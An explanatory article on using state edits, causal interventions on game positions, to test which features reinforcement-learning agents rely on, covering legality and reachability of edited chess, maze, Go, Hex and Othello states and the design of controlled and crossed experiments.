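# Editing game states to test which features an agent uses

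## What is a state edit, and what can it show that watching the agent cannot?

A state edit is a change a researcher makes to the position in a game to find out what an agent relies on when it chooses a move. The researcher might move the goal or remove a piece, let the game program produce the agent's input from the altered position as usual, and check whether the agent behaves differently. Games suit this technique because the program keeps a complete record of the position, and anyone with access to that record can change one entry and leave the rest alone.

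Most agents studied this way are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself towards the choices that brought reward. Nobody tells the network which aspects of the position to use. People who watch it play soon form a hypothesis about a feature, meaning a property of the state that the agent is thought to represent and use. They might decide, for instance, that it is heading for the exit. The hypothesis may well be right, but watching more games of the same kind often cannot show whether it is.

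### From the game state to the action

Four things stand in a line between the game and the agent's move:

game state → observation → activations → action

The game state is the program's record of where each object is, whose turn it is and what the score is. The program uses this record to produce an observation, which is all the agent receives. The observation may be a screen image or a list of numbers, one for each square. The agent's network processes the observation layer by layer, computing numbers called activations, and the last layers turn these into a choice of action. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) drew this chain for Atari video games to show that experimenters can intervene at different points in it, and that the choice of point matters.

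A state edit changes the game state before the game draws the image. Every later step runs as it does in ordinary play, so the network receives an image that the game itself drew. With a pixel change, the experimenter blurs or greys out part of the image after the game has drawn it and leaves the game state as it was. Saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output, usually come from such changes. Atrey and colleagues object that the game would never draw such an image, so the network's response to it may mean little.

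An activation edit is made later still, inside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which a small network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Experimenters found the board position recorded in the network's activations. When they altered it there, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Activation patching is a variant that copies activations from the network's run on one state into its run on another.

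The agent's network usually has two outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each available move. The value output estimates the result in a board game, or the sum of future rewards in a video game, with later rewards counting for less. A state edit can change either output without changing the other much, so a claim about what an agent "uses" should specify which output the researcher measured.

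Suppose a maze is a corridor of five squares, with the agent on the middle square and a piece of cheese at the right-hand end. We copy the state and move the cheese to the left-hand end, changing nothing else. The two states are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small respect. If the hypothesis is that the agent goes where the cheese is, the agent should be less likely to move right in the copy. Suppose the policy network gives the move "right" a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.2 in the copy. That is a drop of 0.7 in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

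Researchers often report such a shift in log odds, the logarithm of p divided by (1 minus p). Here the log odds fall from 2.20 to −1.39, a shift of about 3.6. The scale is useful near the extremes, where a small change in probability can be a large change in the odds. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 shifts the log odds by only 0.4, while a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 shifts them by 2.3, because the chance of doing anything else has fallen to a tenth.

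Instead of editing states, a researcher can try to find the feature inside the network directly, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained after the network is finished to read a feature from its activations. For the Othello network, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cites probes that recovered the contents of single squares with an error rate of roughly 2 percent. The same kind of probe failed on a network with random, untrained weights, so the trained network's activations did encode the board in some sense.

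A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives several ways an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the feature, or later layers may not use the information it found. A sufficiently flexible probe can even score well by exploiting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which must then be tested with interventions such as state edits. Unlike a probe, a state edit can show that behaviour depends on a feature, but it can't show where in the network the feature is represented or in what form.

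### Observing and intervening

The trouble with probes reflects the general difference between observing a quantity and setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the standard notation for this difference, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y has the value y, given that X is observed to have the value x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y has the value y when someone intervenes to set X to x.

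Observing a value and setting it can give very different results. A value that arises in the ordinary way carries information about its cause and that cause's other effects, but an experimenter who sets the value removes this information by cutting the link to the usual causes. Medical trials rely on this. If a coin flip decides who takes a drug, education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would, so they cannot explain a difference in recovery.

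If a game-playing agent has no memory and observes the entire position, its move depends only on that position and perhaps on a random number, so it doesn't matter whether the position arose in play or a researcher typed it in. The difference between watching and editing matters when the question is about a single feature, because features go together in ordinary play. For example, the stronger side tends to have both more pieces and more room to move, and a level designer may always put the exit in the same corner. Watching the agent do well when the exit is in the corner shows only what it does when everything that normally accompanies such an exit is also present.

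### Two agents that looked the same

Delétang, Grau-Moya, Martic and colleagues (2021) built a case in which two features are perfectly correlated. Their paper, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, is an early statement of the method, though Atrey and colleagues had already edited the states of Atari games. Delétang and colleagues work through six questions that an analyst might ask about an agent, and argue that watching alone cannot answer any of them.

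The maze is T-shaped. The agent walks up a corridor to a junction and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and one always goes with a pill on the left, the other with a pill on the right. According to the notes in Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, the code for the experiments, the floor and the pill's position both depend on which type of world the program draws at the start, so neither causes the other. Agent A trained in mazes of this kind, while Agent B trained in mazes where the floor and the pill's position varied independently.

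In the matched mazes, both agents go to the pill nearly every time. For agent A, P(turn left | pill left) = 0.996. A could be seeing the pill and walking to it, or ignoring the pill and choosing its turn by the floor. Both strategies produce the same turn in every one of these mazes, so watching any number of further episodes would not show which one A uses.

Then the experimenters set the pill's place themselves and randomized the floor. Agent A's probability of turning left when the pill was on the left fell to P(turn left | do(pill left)) = 0.536, a drop in log odds from 5.5 to 0.1. When they set the floor and randomized the pill's place, A almost always turned to the side that went with that floor in training. Agent B followed the pill wherever the experimenters put it, and when they set the floor instead, it turned left and right about equally often.

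The arithmetic behind 0.536 repays a closer look, because it excludes an explanation that the bare number seems to allow. When the experimenters put the pill on the left, the floor is still grass half the time and sand half the time. So the result is an average over two kinds of maze:

P(left | do(pill left)) = ½ · P(left | pill left, matching floor) + ½ · P(left | pill left, other floor)

The first kind is the matched maze, where A goes left with probability 0.996. Since the average is 0.536, the probability in the second kind must be about 0.08. So A turned right roughly nine times in ten when the pill was visible on the left but the floor was the "wrong" one.

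A was consistently following the floor, not just confused by mismatched mazes, which it had never seen in training. An agent that turned at random whenever floor and pill disagreed would have scored ½ · 0.996 + ½ · 0.5, or about 0.75, and A's measured score was well below that.

An observer could have told the agents apart by watching if mismatched mazes had sometimes occurred without editing. In the released code, a setting controls how strongly floor and pill are linked, and with anything less than a perfect link, an observer would eventually see enough mismatches. State edits produce these mismatches on demand. They require a game whose complete state a program can read and write back, and the code requires this of any environment it works with. The code also stores the agent's memory and random seed with the game state, so that two runs can start from the same point and differ only in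 the edit.

### An edit in the middle of an episode

An agent with memory may base its move on things that are no longer on the board. Delétang and colleagues studied this in another maze. The floor at the start signals which side the pill is on, but the agent sees only the squares around it, so the signal is out of view by the time it has gone down a wide corridor to the junction. They tested one agent with an internal memory and one without, and both usually turned the correct way. How did the agent without a memory do this?

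The agent without internal memory walked along one wall or the other according to the signal. At the junction, it used its position to choose which way to turn, so it was in effect storing the signal in the environment. The experimenters tested this by pushing each agent across to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. The agent with internal memory still turned to the correct side, while the one without it mostly turned to the wrong side. The push changed only where the agent stood, not the pill or the signal. Successful runs alone would not have shown which agent depended on its position.

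### What a test has to state in advance

These experiments are persuasive because each could have come out the other way. Some claims about agents are harder to refute. Atrey and colleagues quote a published interpretation that an agent noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and remark that it is unclear how anyone could show this to be false. They recommend that researchers state the concepts a claim involves, what the agent has learned about them and the behaviour that should result. For a state edit, this means that before running anything, the researcher should write down the feature, the edit, the predicted change and the result that would refute the hypothesis.

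*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The paper uses state edits to test whether the agent's value estimate reflects this rule, or whether diamonds raise the estimate merely because reward tends to be near them. The table compares this test with those of Delétang and colleagues.

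| Feature | Edit | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the pill | Place the pill on one side, whatever the floor | The agent turns to the pill's side | Turns split about evenly |
| Signal stored in the agent's position | Push the agent to the opposite wall | The agent turns to the wrong side | The agent still turns correctly |
| Whether the diamond is collectable | Remove the diamond, the pickaxe or both | The value estimate is highest with both present | The estimate is as high for a diamond without a pickaxe |

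Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states in which the agent held a pickaxe and faced a diamond, and made the three altered versions of each. They edited the observation, a list of the objects in view and the agent's possessions, rather than the state itself. This works much like a state edit as long as the game could have produced the resulting list. The state with both diamond and pickaxe received the highest value in 95.61 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The same study found that extra items in the inventory generally lower the value estimate, apparently because a full inventory is a sign that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. Under the rival hypothesis, that the network responds to the diamond regardless of the pickaxe, the version with the diamond but no pickaxe should therefore have received the highest value.

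One weakness of this test is that, in every set of four, the state predicted to get the highest value was also the only unedited one. If the network gave lower values to any edited state, the prediction would come true whether or not the network used the hypothesised feature. A control edit of the same kind and size that leaves that feature unchanged would measure this effect.

Another of their tests is less exposed to this objection. They measured how much the presence of water adds to the value estimate, and predicted that it would add most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health. Because this test compares differences, a fixed penalty for edited input largely cancels out. The prediction held in 82.25 percent of 9,473 states, and a matching one about food held in 83.24 percent of 9,692. These figures are lower than the diamond test's but arguably better evidence. However, all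 of these tests concern the value estimate. To learn whether a thirsty agent turns towards the water, one would have to run the same edits and record its moves.

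## When is an edited state legal?

A game program normally keeps positions within the rules because it starts from a permitted position and accepts only legal moves. A researcher who overwrites an entry in the program's record bypasses this safeguard and has to supply another. There are five separate requirements, and checking them can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to a long analysis by hand.

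| Requirement | Question | Chess position that fails | What can check it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed encoding | Can the program read the state and produce the agent's input from it? | A row of nine squares | The program's own loader, at once |
| Static rules | Does the position, taken by itself, break a rule? | White has two kings | A rules library, in a fraction of a second |
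| Reachability | Does some sequence of legal moves lead here from a permitted start? | White pawns on a2, a3 and b2 | A search for such a game or a proof that none exists, usually in seconds but sometimes by hand |
| Solvability | Can the player still achieve the goal? | Only the two kings remain | A solver, which is instant in a maze and may never finish on a large puzzle |
| Plausibility | Would real play produce something like this? | White has six knights | Game records and human judgement, with no agreed test |

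The order runs only roughly from least to most strict. A chess position that no game could produce may still have an obvious best move, and a puzzle state that players often reach may be unsolvable. Chess programmers often use "legal" to mean reachable, but here a legal state is one that the program can read and that breaks no static rule.

### A bishop that could not have left home

A researcher might edit the starting position in chess by moving White's dark-squared bishop from its home square, c1, to g5. This leaves the number of each kind of piece unchanged. The researcher might then check the result with python-chess, a Python library of chess rules. According to python-chess' *Source code for chess*, its status function looks for a fixed list of faults and returns a flag for each one it finds. The faults include a missing or extra king, more than 16 pieces or 8 pawns on one side, a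 pawn on the first or last rank, and a player who has just moved but whose king is in check. The bishop on g5 triggers no flag, so the position passes.

No game can produce it, though. A bishop moves diagonally, and the only squares diagonally next to c1 are b2 and d2, where white pawns stand. Pawns only move forward, so these two have never moved and the bishop could never have left c1. The bishop on g5 can't be a pawn that crossed the board and became a bishop either, because White still has all eight pawns. The argument works at any stage of a game, as long as White has eight pawns, including those on b2 and d2.

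According to the notes in the python-chess code, a position with a valid status is not necessarily reachable. The function rejects some positions based on the last move, such as some double checks that no single move could have given, but it does not test whether earlier moves were possible.

*On the number of chess positions* (Osterlund, 2022) gives another example. No rule in the official laws of chess forbids white pawns on a2, a3 and b2 at the same time, but where pawns start and how they move make the position impossible. The pawn on a3 must have come from a2 or b2, and the pawns now on those squares have never moved.

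Edits that researchers actually use could produce both of these positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela, a strong chess network, and generated edited positions automatically. Their program added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved another piece to an empty square. They discarded illegal results, and their example is a position where the side not to move is in check, which is a static fault. If the filter checks only for static faults, it would let through both the bishop on g5 and the extra pawn on a3. The developers of shakmaty, another chess library, write in its documentation that rejecting every illegal position is not feasible. They instead ask whether common chess software can handle the position.

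### What a reachability check costs

Showing whether a position is reachable takes either a game that ends in it or a proof that no such game exists. One approach is to work backwards from the position. In *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020) describe the "unmoves" used to do this, in which pieces retrace their steps, pawns go backwards and captured pieces reappear. The proof about the bishop was so short because a pawn on its home rank has no unmove.

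Brunner and colleagues also proved that the general problem, on n × n boards, is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with n. The theorem concerns ever larger boards, so it doesn't establish how hard the problem is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, but it is a reason not to expect a simple rule that covers every case.

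Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, reports an estimate of how many positions on the ordinary board are reachable, which is what "legal" means in the title. Filling each of the 64 squares with any of the twelve kinds of piece or leaving it empty gives 13^64 arrangements, about 2 × 10^71. Tromp's project first narrowed these to about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates that are certain to include every reachable position. Tromp then numbered the candidates and devised a procedure that turns any number back into its position, so drawing a random number gives a random candidate.

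Tromp drew two million candidates this way. With the help of other people, and above all of a program by Osterlund, the project found for each one either a game that reaches it or a proof that none does. Of the two million, 112,754 were reachable. The estimate follows directly:

112,754 / 2,000,000 × 0.98 × 8.73 × 10^45 ≈ 4.82 × 10^44

The factor 0.98 corrects for positions that have more than one number. The margin of error is about 0.03 × 10^44 at 95 percent confidence.

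So roughly 94 percent of the candidates could never occur in a game, even though Tromp had already excluded everything he knew how to exclude. Unreachable positions ought to be much rarer among edited positions than among random arrangements, because an edit changes only one piece in a position from a real game.

Osterlund estimated that analysing 100 million random positions would take about 100 days on a 24-core computer and leave around 6,500 positions for people to work out by hand. That is about two seconds per position on one core, with fewer than one in 10,000 left undecided. At this rate, a researcher could check a thousand edited positions in about 35 minutes on a single core. The actual time may well differ, because the tool is optimised for random positions, according to a comment in GitHub's *Exit proofgame after it finds a list of moves*. Still, it would be hard to justify skipping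 the check in a chess study on the grounds that it wasn't feasible.

### Positions with nothing left to play for

A reachable position may still be useless for an experiment because the game is already over. Under the rules of the international chess federation, which Brunner and colleagues quote, a game is drawn as soon as neither player could checkmate the other by any series of legal moves. Removing the last pawn can cause such a draw. Chess servers long treated the rule as too computationally demanding to apply, but CHA-Solver's *chasolver 3.0.0* describes a program that determines with certainty whether a checkmate is still possible. The python-chess status function also does not reject a position in which the player to move is already checkmated, which leaves the agent no move to choose. Even when the game is still in progress, most experiments need a known correct move in the edited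 position, and finding it takes a stronger engine or another reference solver.

Plausibility is harder to define. The positions in Tromp's sample often contain several extra rooks and knights, and the programmer Richard Delorme objected that they look unlike anything from real games. He suggested limiting the number of promoted pieces and excluding positions that players could reach only by overlooking obvious captures or mates. In the same online discussion, Laight (2025) proposed counting a position as plausible if it appears in a database of games, and using the number of repeated positions to estimate how many more plausible ones exist. That test would be too strict for edited positions, since most positions from the middle of a new game are not in any database either. Tromp expects every definition to exclude some positions that have occurred and to admit many that never would. Changing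 one piece in a position from a real game at least avoids the large numbers of promoted pieces seen in Tromp's sample.

### Mazes without loops

Which maze states are possible depends mostly on the program that generates the levels. The main maze studies use Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Its Maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese, builds levels with Kruskal's algorithm (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). The algorithm removes walls at random, but only between regions that are not yet connected (*Performative Thinking?*, 2025). A maze with n cells starts as n separate regions and ends as one. Each removal joins two regions, so the finished maze has exactly n − 1 open passages and no loops. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving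 Policy Network* that only one shortest path therefore connects any two squares.

A single wall edit always breaks this pattern. Adding a wall across a passage cuts the maze in two, and the cheese may end up in the part that the mouse can't enter. Removing a wall between two cells creates a loop, which the agent never saw in training. To stay within the class, the researcher has to close one passage and open another that crosses the same cut. Here is a maze of six cells, with lines for open passages:

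```
Original         After the swap

a — b — c        a — b   c
|       |        |       |
d — e   f        d — e — f
```

Closing the passage between b and c separates a, b, d and e from c and f. Opening the one between e and f joins the two parts again, and the maze still has five passages for six cells. Opening the passage between b and e instead would have made a loop of a, b, e and d and left c and f cut off, because b and e are on the same side of the cut. A short program can verify any such swap by counting the passages and checking that every cell can be reached from every other.

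The swap also makes a usable test because, with the mouse at e and the cheese at c, it changes the correct first step from left to right. It also shortens the route from four steps to two, which a researcher would have to consider when interpreting the result. Kruskal's algorithm could have produced the edited maze, but it does not produce all mazes equally often. *Performative Thinking?* mentions a bias towards short local connections and dead ends, so a swap that creates a long winding corridor gives a possible but less typical maze.

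The cheese can be moved to any open square without changing the maze's passages. Whether the edited state counts as reachable depends on which starting states are allowed. Mini and colleagues mainly studied an agent trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region. A maze with the cheese at the bottom left is legal and solvable, but it could not have appeared in that agent's training.

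Even games that share a generator can need different constraints. In Chaser, another Procgen game, the program also starts with Kruskal's algorithm but then removes walls until no dead ends remain. Loops are normal there, and an edit that creates a dead end takes the level outside the class. In Heist, where the player needs coloured keys to open locks, Cobbe and colleagues place the keys and locks at random, provided the level is solvable. Moving a key behind the lock it opens makes a level that the generator would reject.

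### Sokoban, Go, Hex and Othello

In Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets and cannot pull them. A standard level has as many boxes as targets, so an edit that adds a box must also add a target. The greater danger is a deadlock, a state that can no longer be solved. A box in a corner can never leave it, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. Even an edit that moves no boxes can cause this, because a new wall next to a box may turn its square into a corner. A quick test finds boxes in corners, but boxes can also block one another in complicated ways, and then only a solver can show that a solution exists. If the solver runs out of time, the level may or may not be solvable. One can avoid the search by starting from a solved level and pulling the boxes off their targets, since the player can then solve the new level by pushing them back along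 the same route.

In Go, the legality of an edited state depends on the capture rule, which *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) sets out. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and adjacent stones of one colour form a chain that shares them. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the chain is removed from the board. Every chain in a legal state therefore has at least one liberty. If an added stone fills a chain's last liberty, the researcher must either reject the edit or remove the captured chain, which may change many points at once.

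Bläser and Czerner point out that many studies of the complexity of games ignore reachability. Reachability is easy to check for a Go board, because every board on which all chains have a liberty is reachable. Suppose the players place the stones one at a time, in any order, and pass when it is not their colour's turn. While a chain is incomplete, the empty points of its missing stones serve as liberties. Once it is complete, it has the same liberty as in the final position, so no capture ever occurs. Because players may pass, the number of stones doesn't determine whose turn it is, so the researcher has to set that separately. Changing it by accident changes the question put to the agent.

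In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Nobody captures and nobody passes, so the stone counts do determine the turn: they are equal when the first player is to move, and the first player is one stone ahead otherwise. Adding a single stone either breaks this rule or hands the move to the other player. To keep the turn, one can move an existing stone or add one of each colour. If the counts are right and neither side has completed its connection, the position is reachable, since the players could have placed those stones in any order. (This leaves aside the optional rule that lets the second player swap sides after the first move.)

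Othello starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Every new disc is therefore next to an existing one, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Discs are never removed, so in any legal position they form a single connected group that covers the four central squares. Adding a disc to an empty corner of the board usually breaks this rule. Changing a disc's colour never does, but it can still make the position unreachable. After Black's first move there are always four black discs and one white one, so recolouring any of the five gives a position that cannot occur in a game.

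### Editing the board or the list of moves

A researcher can change the list of moves instead of the board and let the program replay the game. The resulting position is always reachable, and all the program's other records are consistent with it. But this kind of edit is less precise. To bring the bishop to g5 by legal moves, White first has to move the b-pawn or the d-pawn out of its way. If White plays the d-pawn to d3 and then the bishop to g5 while Black moves a knight out and back, the result differs from the starting position in two pieces rather than one. In a longer game, changing an early move can make later moves illegal. In Othello, it can also change the colour of discs all over the board.

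Some networks, such as the Othello network that learned from lists of moves, never receive a board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced that network, tested edits to its activations on 1,000 cases with reachable boards and 1,000 with unreachable ones. No list of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so a state edit could not have presented one to the network. The paper describes these boards as by definition "far from anything encountered in the training distribution". They are outside that distribution, but they need not be far from it. The position with the bishop on g5, for example, is unreachable, but it would be reachable if one pawn were a single square further forward.

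### Parts of the state that are not on the board

Two game states can differ even when their boards are identical. In chess, a player may castle, moving king and rook together, only if neither piece has moved. The board cannot show this, so the program stores the right to castle separately, and Leela receives it as a separate input. Suppose an edit moves White's rook from h1 to h4 but keeps the stored right to castle with it. The python-chess status function reports an error because it requires the rook to be in its corner and the king on its home square. It also checks the record for en passant, a capture available for one move after a pawn advances two squares, and reports an error if an edit removes that pawn but keeps the record.

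Other records can change without warning. Chess programs count the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a long enough run without either permits a draw. If a position saved in the EPD text format omits this count, python-chess sets it to zero when loading the position.

Past positions are also part of the state in some games. As Bläser and Czerner stress, Go under Chinese rules forbids any move that recreates an earlier board, so the full state consists of the board and its history. The rule matters most in a ko, where the players could otherwise capture and recapture a single stone forever. Suppose White has just captured in a ko, and a researcher adds a stone in a distant corner of the current board only. Before the edit, Black's recapture was illegal because it would have restored the previous board. After the edit, the program will allow it, because the resulting board contains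 the added stone and the previous board doesn't. To prevent this, the researcher must also add the stone to the earlier boards.

A network may also take past states as input. The original Leela takes the last eight boards, so if only the newest one is edited, a piece appears to have made an illegal move. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining Leela to play without the earlier boards.

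The same problem arises in video games when an agent receives stacked frames. A single image of a ball shows its position but not its direction, so agents often receive several recent images together. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, gave their Atari agents four. If a researcher moves the ball across the screen, the newest image shows it in the new place and the other three show it in the old one, so the edit also makes the ball seem to move very fast. The researcher can redraw the older images to match, or let the game run until all four images date from after the edit, although other things will have moved by then. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied receives only the current image and has no memory, so they could move the cheese at any point without creating this conflict.

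A recurrent agent carries numbers forward from each step to the next, so an edit can contradict its memory. Some Procgen games, including Maze, have versions that show only a small patch around the player and so require memory. An agent that has already passed the cheese may remember where it was. If the researcher then moves the cheese, the agent may head for the remembered place, even if it would follow the cheese whenever it could see it. Clearing the memory removes the conflict but also everything else the agent had learned about the maze. If the same actions are still possible in the edited maze, it is usually better to make the edit at the start of the episode and replay them, so that the memory forms after the edit. A researcher who wants to study memory may create the conflict on purpose, as Delétang and colleagues did when they pushed an agent across a corridor and left its memory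 unchanged.

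## How can an edit change one feature and not several?

A legal edit can still change more than one feature. In the chess position below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (k is a king, r a rook, b a bishop and p a pawn). It is White's turn, and moving the rook from e1 to e8 is checkmate because the rook attacks the king along the top row and Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

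```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . B . .
2  . r . . . P P P
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Suppose a network gives this move a high probability, and a researcher wants to know whether the mate is the reason. Putting the rook on f1 removes the mate, but it also gives up the open e-file, cuts the rook's available moves from 12 to 5 and takes away one of the white king's two free squares. The move to e8 also becomes illegal, so its probability is zero whatever the network has learned. Putting the rook on e3 keeps the mate, but then the rook no longer guards the first row, and Black can give check on b1 without losing a rook.

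These are fat-hand edits, which unintentionally change other relevant properties along with the intended one. The term comes from work on causal inference. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005), Scheines asks what an intervention on X must be like before a change in Y shows that X causes Y. If the intervention also acts directly on Y, the inference fails. If it reaches Y through a third variable Z, the researcher can still compare cases in which Z has the same value. Making the move to e8 illegal is a direct effect on Y, while the king's free squares are a Z that the researcher could hold constant. Atrey and colleagues applied the term to game-playing agents and give the example of teleporting the player's character to a new place.

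Every feature of a chess position is computed from the same board, so any edit changes more than one thing under some description. A researcher can list the other properties that could plausibly affect the move, then hold them constant or cancel them out.

### Control edits and the effect estimate

A better edit moves Black's pawn from h7 to h6. The king can now escape to h7, so the rook's move is only a check, but it is still legal and White's pieces are where they were. The pawn move might still affect the network for some reason unrelated to the mate. To measure this, a control edit moves Black's other pawn from a7 to a6 instead, which is also a one-square pawn move but leaves the mate in place.

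The estimate is a difference of differences. If L is the log odds of the rook's move to e8, then:

effect = [L(target edit) − L(original)] − [L(control edit) − L(original)]

The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

| State | Is the move mate? | Probability | Log odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.75 | 1.10 | |
| Target edit, h7 to h6 | No | 0.25 | −1.10 | −2.20 |
| Control edit, a7 to a6 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.48 |

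The effect is −2.20 − (−0.48) = −1.72, so losing the mate multiplies the odds of the move by about 0.18. Since both edits start from the same position, L(original) cancels, and the estimate is the target's log odds minus the control's. Running the original is still useful because it shows how large the control shift is. If the control edit had shifted the log odds by −2, the network would be reacting strongly to a harmless change, and the estimate would be a small difference between two large numbers.

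A study would repeat this for many positions and average the results. The margin of error should be based on the number of original positions, because edits of the same position are not independent tests.

### Crossed designs

The a-pawn is an imperfect control because it stands far from the king. Perhaps the network gives less probability to a rook check whenever a pawn in front of the king has moved, whether or not the check is mate. The other two pawns near the king cannot serve as controls, because advancing either one also opens an escape square.

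A crossed design gets round this by varying two things independently and testing every combination. Here the second thing is White's bishop, which can stand on f3 or d3. From d3 it attacks h7, so the king can't escape there even after the pawn has moved. The probabilities are again illustrative:

| | Pawn on h7 | Pawn on h6 | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop on f3 | 0.75 (mate) | 0.25 (no mate) | −2.20 |
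| Bishop on d3 | 0.80 (mate) | 0.70 (mate) | −0.54 |

The pawn makes the same move in both rows, but the move removes the mate only in the first. Subtracting the second shift from the first gives −1.66. The subtraction cancels any reaction to the pawn's position alone, which affects both rows, and any general preference for one bishop square.

This works only if the separate influences add up on the scale used, and the choice of scale can change the conclusion. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato tests every combination of two white rooks and a black queen, with the kings always present. Spinnato converts evaluations from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, into White's chance of winning. Against the queen, White's chance is 50 percent with both rooks, about 28 percent with either one and 1.7 percent with neither.

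The rook on e3 therefore adds 22 percentage points when the other rook is present and 27 when it is absent, so the rooks seem to contribute almost independently. In log odds, the same rook adds 0.96 in the first case and 3.13 in the second, which looks like a strong interaction. Both calculations are correct, so the researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Different, graded and reversed edits

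Advancing Black's g-pawn would also remove the mate from the first position, because it frees g7 for the king. So would placing Black's rook on b8, where it could capture the white rook on e8. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a reason to try several edits. In their invented example, total cholesterol combines a kind that causes heart disease with a kind that prevents it. Raising the harmful kind to bring the total to "medium" gives a 0.8 probability of disease, while reaching the same total with the protective kind gives 0.1. Researchers who used only one method would get a single probability and couldn't tell from it that the other method has the opposite effect.

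"Mate is available" also summarises several facts about the board. If all three edits lower the log odds of the move, the network probably responds to the mate or something close to it. If only the pawn edits lower them, it may be responding to the row of pawns in front of the king. Each edit needs its own control. For the rook edit, the control could move the rook to b6, from which it cannot defend against the mate. The results should also be reported separately, just as in the cholesterol example, where an average of 0.8 and 0.1 would describe neither way of changing cholesterol.

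When a feature comes in degrees, an experimenter can change it by different amounts. In the video game Amidar, Atrey and colleagues moved enemies nearer to the player or farther away. If the network only reacts to being shown an edited state, most of the reaction should appear with the smallest edit, whereas a response to distance should grow with the size of the change. Side effects can grow too, so the control edits should get larger along with the target edits. An agent with memory should start each edit from the same saved state so that the effects of one edit don't carry over into the next.

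A reversed edit starts from positions where the feature is absent and adds it. This addresses the weakness of the Crafter test by Naderi and colleagues, where the state predicted to have the highest value was always the unedited one. Suppose the mate adds f to the log odds and any edit subtracts a penalty e. Removing the mate then shifts the log odds by −f − e, and adding it shifts them by f − e. If the measured shifts were −2.2 and +1.4, for example, f would be half the difference between them, or 1.8, and e would be 0.4. This assumes that the penalty is the same in both directions. Undoing an edit is a weaker test, but it is a useful check on the program. A network with no memory should return to exactly its original probabilities, and if it doesn't, some hidden part of the state has changed.

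### Separating two distances in a maze

In a maze, moving the cheese usually changes two distances at once: the number of steps to reach it and the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues treat these as separate features, and only the first determines how long the trip takes. To separate them, one can look for tiles that are equally far away by path but not in a straight line:

```
        A — f
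            |
        c — d
        |   |
        B   e
            |
... o — M — o
```

The mouse is at M, and the passage on its left leads to the rest of the maze. Moving the cheese from A to B reduces its straight-line distance from the mouse from three cells to one. Both tiles are five steps away by routes that begin with a step to the right, and both are directly above the mouse, so the path length, first step and direction of the cheese stay the same. If the network uses path length alone, the probability of moving right should be the same for both tiles. If straight-line closeness matters, that probability should be higher when the cheese is on B.

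The one remaining difference is that A is nearer the top of the maze, which could matter for an agent that always found the cheese near the top-right corner in training. Running the test again with this part of the maze flipped upside down puts both tiles below the mouse, and the tile with the shorter straight-line distance is then nearer the top. Averaging the two versions largely cancels out a preference for cheese near the top.

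To vary path length instead, an experimenter can leave the cheese on B, close the passage between c and d, and open one between B and e. This shortens the route from five steps to three, while the straight-line distance is still one cell and the first step is still to the right. A matching control also swaps one passage for another, closing the one between d and f and opening one between A and c, but keeps the route to B five steps long. Neither swap creates a loop or cuts off a cell.

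A table that combines short and long paths with short and long straight-line distances would be harder to fill, because a path can't be shorter than the straight line. If the straight-line distances are two and six cells, even the short paths must be at least six steps.

### Finding the correct move

To predict how behaviour should change, the researcher needs to know the best action before and after the edit. This is easy in a maze without loops because there is only one shortest route. In chess, a reference solver has to find the best move, and the answer may be less clear than expected. For instance, after Black's pawn moves to h6, White still has an extra bishop, and the rook check is hardly a mistake. A network that still plays the check may have detected the change, so the researcher should predict only that the check becomes less likely. Putting Black's rook on b8 allows a stronger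 prediction, because the check on e8 then loses White's rook for nothing.

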